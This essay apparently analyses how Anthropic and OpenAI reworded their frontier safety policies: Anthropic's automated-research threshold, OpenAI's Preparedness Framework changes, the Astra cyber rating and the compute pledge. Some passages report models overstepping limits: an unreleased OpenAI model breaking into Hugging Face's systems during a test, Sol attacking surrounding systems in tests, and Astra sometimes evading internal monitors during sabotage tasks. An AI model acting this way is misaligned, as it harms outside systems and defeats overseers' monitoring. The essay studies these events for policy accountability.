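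Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. In the same essay, he calls for legislation that would include "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, but it would apply to every company, which is consistent with the collective-action argument.

The November delay shows that Anthropic can stop for a while without being forced to. It is much weaker evidence that the company would stop for as long as safety required, because Amodei, in explaining the delay, named no measurable standard that the new security and alignment must meet. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. If training resumes then, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company met its standard or settled for less.

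## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that can replace AI researchers or greatly speed up their work. The company worries that such AI could make new models dangerous faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic has reworded the threshold repeatedly, including three times in 2026, and in November 2026 it decided that it had met the latest version. The rewordings may have delayed the crossing but did not prevent it. Anthropic changed the consequences of crossing the threshold much more than it changed the definition.

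### From self-copying to research

The first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for automated AI research. The closest threshold covered autonomous replication and adaptation, which means an AI system copying itself onto other computers, obtaining the resources to keep running and getting around obstacles without human help. A model that could do this needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic tested for the underlying skills with tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

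In October 2024, version 2.0 turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but no longer had to apply them. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now thought such abilities did not call for ASL-3. The change weakened the policy, but Anthropic made it openly, because the changelog gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason together.

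Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 version 2.1 split it into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4 (for research and development), covered a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic had to protect such a model with ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explaining what the company had done about them. The higher level, AI R&D-5, covered a model that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic had to be able to protect such a model from theft by states.

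### The last ruling on AI R&D-4

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The policy then in force treated the threshold as crossed if the company could not rule it out, so Anthropic was getting close to having to declare a crossing. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, no longer included AI R&D-4.

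The timing looks bad, but a ruling that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have required little new action from Anthropic, and would mostly have changed what it said about the model. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 along with its ruling. Such a report covers much of what an affirmative case would.

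Removing the AI R&D-4 level did take an early warning out of the policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold with lighter requirements, though by then it was no longer easy to measure.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report and found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the results meant little because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and had considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced anyone.

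METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. Other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

### Three wordings in five months

| | February 2026 (version 3.0) | April 2026 (version 3.1) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing staff | No separate test | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Same |
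| Pace of progress | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace | Same |
| Baseline for the pace | 2018–2024 | The pace expected without significant help from AI | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace seen without such help |
| Cause | The model, with no test for separating its effect from other factors | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to factors such as staff or computing power | Same |
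| Where the trend leads | Not stated | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration | It "seems likely" to |

Anthropic described the April change on its website as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant the first. The February text supports this reading, since it refers to compressing "AI progress". But Anthropic did not mention on the website that it had also changed the baseline, from a fixed historical period to an estimate of what would have happened without AI. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company did acknowledge "some substantive changes" to the threshold, without describing them. The new baseline is visible in the marked-up comparison that Anthropic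 published.

### How the present definition works

The July wording can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", and it has several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes, or expects, overall AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate.
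2. The pace must be double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

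In a footnote, Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. If computing power still only tripled that year, algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). AI that improves only the algorithms would therefore have to triple their rate of progress to double the overall rate.

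The July wording added the second baseline to exclude one particular case. Let *r* be the actual pace of progress, *n* the pace expected without AI's help and *h* the fastest pace seen before AI helped much. The April wording required

*r* ≥ 2*n*,

and the July wording requires

*r* ≥ 2 × max(*n*, *h*).

Suppose progress had always run at a pace of 1 and would now have slowed to 0.5 without AI, perhaps because new data centers were late, but AI tools kept it at 1. This counts as a doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that the trend might well then continue flat, with the slowdown elsewhere cancelling out the speed-up from AI, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

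The reasoning is sound but incomplete. People can keep up with a steady pace as well as before, but a company in that position would already get half its progress from AI. If the data centers then opened, its pace could jump even if the AI did not improve further, and there would be no warning of this under the July wording.

### Why productivity is a poor guide to the pace

Researchers can feel much more productive without AI progress speeding up nearly as much. In April 2026 Anthropic published a figure of about four times for the productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what a gain of that size would imply. If *L* is the factor by which AI speeds up everything the staff do, the estimate is

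pace of progress ≈ ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓.

The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The last third is progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The pace is about 1.75 times normal when *L* = 4 and reaches twice normal when *L* is about 5.3.

The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Its post also cites an AI Futures Project model in which a doubling would need a factor of about 8. Anthropic's estimate was far higher, at roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40. Redwood Research was very sceptical of that estimate. It also doubted Anthropic's figure of about 4 for the observed gain, and put the true gain at about 1.55.

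This disagreement matters because Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold. By October, staff in informal polls estimated that the best internal model gave them a gain of about 12 times. That would be far more than enough for a doubling by Redwood Research's formula, but far too little by Anthropic's April estimate. The polls are weak evidence, though, because staff voted with emoji reactions.

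### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary by ai.rud.is (2026), says Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure its models' abilities. By then, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

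The private version was less reassuring. It put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

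The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but "less than 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and that difference matters when the threshold is 2. Readers of the public version had no way to know that the company had almost reached the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Anthropic had adopted the stricter July wording only a week before 15 July.

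### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a much closer look between 12 August and 29 October. It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work, held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

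METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores.

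| Analysis of the benchmark index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The low figure for all developers could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

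Anthropic's fairly slow progress before late 2025 may also exaggerate the change. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including them also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot when it began in late 2025.

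Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. That defense is credible, because a method for doubling the pace of AI research would be extremely valuable to a rival and dangerous to spread. METR still noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

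### The threshold in Anthropic's prospectus

At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a document that carries legal liability. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, it admitted that it had already failed to notice one until afterward, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

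In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold" from the earlier text.

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

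The policy rightly counts an acceleration that Anthropic only expects. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the scores would declare too late that it had crossed the threshold. But nobody outside Anthropic can check a forecast that it has not published, and METR was not allowed to share the forecasts it saw.

Anthropic deserves mild criticism for announcing the determination quietly. It disclosed the determination in a public filing before its shares began trading, and under the policy it could have waited until the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. But members of the public who were tracking the safety policy would have looked for the news on the policy's own page.

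### What the determination requires

Anthropic's plan for this threshold is still the one in version 3.0, which includes security research, fuller logging and tests of model behavior. The company had launched the security projects by April. It plans to use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also aims to make its own staff better at breaking its safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to test them. At least one independent outsider is to review the Risk Reports that cover this work. Protection against theft by states is still only a recommendation to the industry.

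The policy's stricter duties apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold. Those duties are the compulsory outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and the two commitments to delay, which also depend on what competitors do. In February the threshold depended on what a single model could do, so the definition matched the duties. Since April the second way of reaching the threshold has depended on the company's pace of progress. Under a literal reading, Anthropic can now be past the threshold without having any highly capable model, which is roughly the position it described in November. The compulsory review would then start only with some future model. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic will allow outside scrutiny anyway, but the company should close this gap in the wording.

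### The old wordings applied to the same evidence

| Wording | On the evidence of July 2026 | On the evidence of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication (2023) | Probably crossed | Probably crossed |
| AI R&D-4 (2025) | Probably crossed, since Anthropic would have had to rule it out | The same, with more confidence |
| AI R&D-5 (2025) | Unknown | Probably crossed |
| February 2026 | Unknown | Pace probably fast enough, but no single model identified |
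| April 2026 | Unknown, but very close | Crossed, if the July wording is |
| July 2026 | Not crossed according to Anthropic; METR thought a crossing plausible | Crossed, according to Anthropic |

The first two verdicts are inferences. Models that have saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests would almost certainly pass tests built on a few hours of expert work. And if Anthropic could barely rule out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6, ruling it out for the stronger models that followed would have been much harder. Neither verdict would have had much practical effect, because ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

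Of the three 2026 wordings, the July version sets the highest bar for the pace, and its conditions include everything in the April version. The fastest sustained pace without AI's help can hardly be lower than the 2018 to 2024 average, so a pace that doubles the former should also double the average. The edits therefore cannot have caused the threshold to be crossed in November, and at most they prevented an earlier crossing.

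It is hard to say whether they did, because the margin was thin. A baseline 1.5 percent lower would have raised METR's figure from 1.97 to 2. The baseline that Anthropic added in July probably made no difference, because it matters only if progress would have slowed without AI, and METR thought that factors other than AI had been speeding progress up. The April change matters more. If progress between 2018 and 2024 was slower than the pace Anthropic would now expect without AI, the February wording set a lower threshold, and the company may have crossed it by the summer. METR's published comparison starts in March 2024, so it can't be used to check this.

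Even the November verdict depends on how one reads the definition. Four days before Anthropic's determination, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. The piece argued that METR had found a doubled pace and had attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

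On a stricter reading, progress must be twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so 2 falls short of the required 2.4. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.7 to meet this standard. That is within the range METR considers possible but well above its central estimate.

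The definition gives some support to Cotra's looser reading. If the pace had to be double what it would be without AI, AI would account for the whole doubling, and there would be little point in also asking whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic has not said which reading it used, though a forecast of further acceleration could satisfy either.

The largest difference is at AI R&D-5. Anthropic now uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean a doubled pace. By that definition, the capabilities described in the November determination would very probably have crossed the 2025 threshold as well. The old policy would then have required Anthropic to protect against theft by states, and to pause if it could not. Under the current policy, the same finding leads to research projects, better logs and more reports. Anthropic made that change in February, before it revised the baseline.

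### The case that the edits were clarifications

Anthropic argues that it has been trying to define something nobody had needed to measure before, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". There is good evidence of this difficulty. Even with unusual access, METR could only narrow the main benchmark estimate to a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The February wording, which set the threshold at a model that could double the pace of progress, also needed work because it gave no way to separate the model's contribution from the effects of more staff or computing power.

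The July edit is the best example of a clarification done properly. Anthropic described the case that had come up in discussion, gave its answer and explained its reasoning, so readers who disagree know what they are disputing. Four months later, it declared that the threshold had been crossed under the strictest wording it had used. If Anthropic had been rewriting the definition to avoid a crossing, it would more likely have rewritten it again.

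The 2026 edits to the acceleration test weaken this defense because they mostly raised the bar or left more to judgment, and Anthropic made them while it was approaching the threshold. Changing "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" does not make anything easier to measure. It requires more confidence before the warning is triggered, which is an odd choice for an early warning. Difficulty of measurement is also a reason to act on a lower and simpler signal, as Anthropic suggested in February, but it had not added one by July.

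## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its compute pledge

OpenAI published its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version's change log covers the best-known changes, but OpenAI left out several duties that it had dropped or narrowed and described other such changes as clarifications. In August 2026 a model came close to the highest danger level, for which OpenAI had not yet written a safeguard standard. OpenAI had also promised in July 2023 to spend a fifth of its computing power on aligning superintelligence, and it later reworded the promise in a way that changed what would count toward it.

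### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without help). OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

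Under these rules, OpenAI could still release a model that, for example, rated high for cybersecurity risk without safeguards, as long as refusals, monitoring or restricted access lowered the rating to medium. The company called its thresholds speculative and said it would keep refining them.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger and also needs safeguards during development.

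| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework | Listed, with a reason |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | A subject for research | Listed |
| Release | Rated medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Described as clarifying how to assess safeguards |
| A rival's weak safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | Described as clarifying "marginal risk" |
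| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | None | Listed as "deprioritized" |
| Tests on fine-tuned models | Required | Given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Not listed |
| Retesting after effective compute more than doubles | Required | No such trigger | Not listed |
| Outside audits of test results | Required, at intervals OpenAI chose | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Not listed |

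OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite are mostly sensible. Its earlier models were too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, but it expected the next ones to be capable of it, so it needed more detailed safeguard plans. It was also releasing models more often, which called for automated tests. And better reasoning methods could give a model new abilities without much extra training, which makes a doubling of compute a less reliable signal for when to test again. That is a good reason to add another trigger, but not to remove the old one without listing the change.

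OpenAI's explanation for dropping the low and medium levels is less convincing. According to the change log, they "were not operationally involved" in the company's preparedness work. But medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model, so the line between medium and high was the most important one in the old framework.

OpenAI objected to the old release rule on technical grounds, calling it "flawed" to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. A good result may only mean that the testers failed to get around the safeguards. OpenAI now collects evidence on each safeguard separately. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

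OpenAI announced the rewrite in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising "stronger requirements" for minimizing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published the same month, disagrees. It points out that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". However, it considers the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the old framework had covered in one sentence. OpenAI had added a requirement for safeguards against misalignment when it uses a model with High cyber abilities widely in-house. This requirement was later the subject of a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

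### Persuasion

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework drew the most attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it now tracked only risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be measurable, severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said persuasion did not meet them and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It would handle persuasion through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

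Slow damage to public debate fits these criteria badly, but the old critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets. It could have kept the critical level and dropped the lower ones. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the argument for removal "entirely unpersuasive". He also reports that OpenAI's own model o3, when asked, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, though a chatbot's answer is weak evidence.

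The subject partly returned a year later because of new laws. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

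### When a rival is careless

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

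These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the careless company. They also prevent one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies had the same clause, the less careful one could not use it to weaken its safeguards further, because it would have to remain more protective than the other. But the more careful company could still lower its safeguards to just above its rival's level.

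A separate passage gives OpenAI more discretion than this clause. In deciding whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. None of the conditions above apply to that judgment. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards for a new model because similar models were already available, without announcing that it had lowered a requirement. The change log mentions OpenAI's focus on marginal risk but does not explain that this focus can make a release easier to approve.

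### Steven Adler and the fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out in April 2025 that the company had reduced its duty to test fine-tuned models and left this out of its list of changes. Fine-tuning is extra training for a particular purpose. A model that gives mediocre answers about viruses may give much better ones after fine-tuning on virology, so tests of the ordinary version can underestimate what an attacker could get out of it.

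The 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework support Adler's account. In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without safeguards. In 2025 it promised tests that approximate what an attacker could extract given the access people will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". In the closest entry in the change log, OpenAI wrote only that the framework gives "more detail" on how the company brings out a model's abilities.

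OpenAI kept part of the idea. It still requires a version of the model that almost never refuses a test question, and notes that this may mean making a separate variant. That covers an attacker who gets past the refusals, but not necessarily one who teaches the model something new. The new approach makes sense if outsiders can only use the model through OpenAI's own service, but somebody who stole the weights could fine-tune them even if OpenAI had never planned to release them.

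The log omits other changes that matter as much. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological or chemical weapon counted as Critical, which restricted its development. The 2025 definition of Critical no longer includes this, so OpenAI could treat such a model as High and keep developing it with strong security. The log also does not mention that OpenAI had stopped promising monthly risk reports to its board, or that the framework no longer assigned the work to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, but its framework has not required one since April 2025.

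At least one change missing from OpenAI's change log made the framework stricter. Under the first part of the 2023 definition, a model was critical in cybersecurity if it could develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires such attacks only on many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI introduced the log as a list of key changes, and some omissions may be due to hurried summarizing. Even so, anyone who relied on the log would have missed the end of the audits.

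### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. The resulting dispute was about which models the company's commitments covered, since OpenAI did not claim to have published the usual evidence in another form.

Neither version of the framework clearly required a system card. In the 2023 version, OpenAI mentioned system cards as one of its existing practices. In the 2025 version, it promised to publish test results for "major deployments" and to apply the framework to "every frontier model" it planned to release. It defined neither term, though it gave o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models. If a company already sells a model that is more dangerous in every tracked category, releasing a weaker one adds little risk, and a full report on it may not be worth the effort.

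Outsiders would normally find the evidence that a model is weaker in its system card, but OpenAI asked people to accept its conclusion about GPT-4.1 without seeing the tests behind it. The framework leaves unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. A short note with the model's scores in each category would have answered most of the criticism.

### High and Critical self-improvement

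The 2025 framework has a separate category for AI that speeds up AI research. A model counts as High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline".

Measuring against a fixed year keeps gradual progress from being overlooked. If AI tools make researchers 30 percent more productive each year for two years after 2024, year-on-year comparisons show a 30 percent gain both times, but productivity has risen to 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times its 2024 level, a gain of 69 percent. Anthropic gave up its fixed baseline in April 2026. OpenAI's baseline gets harder to measure over time, because staff who joined later have no record from 2024 and those who were there may not remember how quickly they worked. OpenAI also gives no figure for how much such an assistant would add.

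Critical means that a model can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The first is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The second is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

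If "several months" means three, there would be time for just over three generations, or about 65 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before the second sign was complete. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and it would come too late to be much use as a warning. The required pace is also far above Anthropic's doubled pace, although the two companies use different baselines. The first sign should come earlier, but OpenAI has not said how it would measure whether an agent is superhuman at research.

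OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, High for self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating probably changed little in practice, because the strong security controls it calls for were already needed for both models, which were rated High for biological and chemical risks. A Critical rating would matter much more, because OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on the tests for Critical biological and cyber abilities, but the only self-improvement level named in its section titles is High.

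### The first Critical model

In 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level in any category, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. If it did have one, its rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. OpenAI deserves credit for acting while it was still unsure. Six months earlier, Anthropic had removed the rule that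 required it to do so.

A separate incident had shown the danger of waiting for certainty. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A policy based on capability thresholds gives no protection if the company misjudges the model's capability.

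OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI described its new monitoring and isolation of research systems in detail, and said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that went further.

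OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This evidence fits the 2025 definition of Critical well. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that a few such systems fell far short of "all software projects", so the 2025 change may have led to an earlier Critical rating.

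Astra went on general release two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but does not appear to have done so. On 1 September it was still using the April 2025 definition. Four weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it was still rating models on the 2025 categories and levels.

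It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting. It stopped some development and continued the rest under tighter controls. One could read its August posts as the specification the rule required, since they describe real and expensive measures. But OpenAI wrote that specification while the model was waiting, and took 25 days from its first warning to decide that Astra had met it. Unlike Anthropic, which dropped its general duty to pause before defining ASL-4, OpenAI kept its duty and defined the standard late. That is better, though OpenAI still set the standard and judged the result itself.

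The evidence for its judgment was mixed. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried in 56 percent of cases. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59 percent for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, one of the safeguards on which the release depended, when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to state that all these protections together reduced Astra's cyber risk to medium, a specific claim that critics could have tested much more easily than "sufficiently minimize."

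### A fifth of which compute?

The compute pledge was separate from the framework. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years.

Many people remembered the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but the words "secured to date" fix the baseline at July 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units of capacity in the first year and doubled it every year. Over four years, it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years of computing.

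| Reading of the pledge | Total for alignment over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 300 | 20% |
| A fixed 20 units from the start | 80 | 5.3% |
| A steady rise from nothing to 20 units | 40 | 2.7% |

The growth rate is invented, but any fast growth would give similar results. The wording fits either of the lower two readings better than the first. It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would have raised the amount.

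In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. These events show that the pledge did not protect the team it was meant to support. They do not strictly prove a broken promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could in theory make up the difference.

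In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had committed in July 2023 to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. His version is more generous than the original pledge in that it isn't limited to compute secured by 2023, but it also replaces research on aligning superintelligence with safety work of any kind. This was a quiet redefinition because Altman didn't acknowledge that the pledge's purpose had changed.

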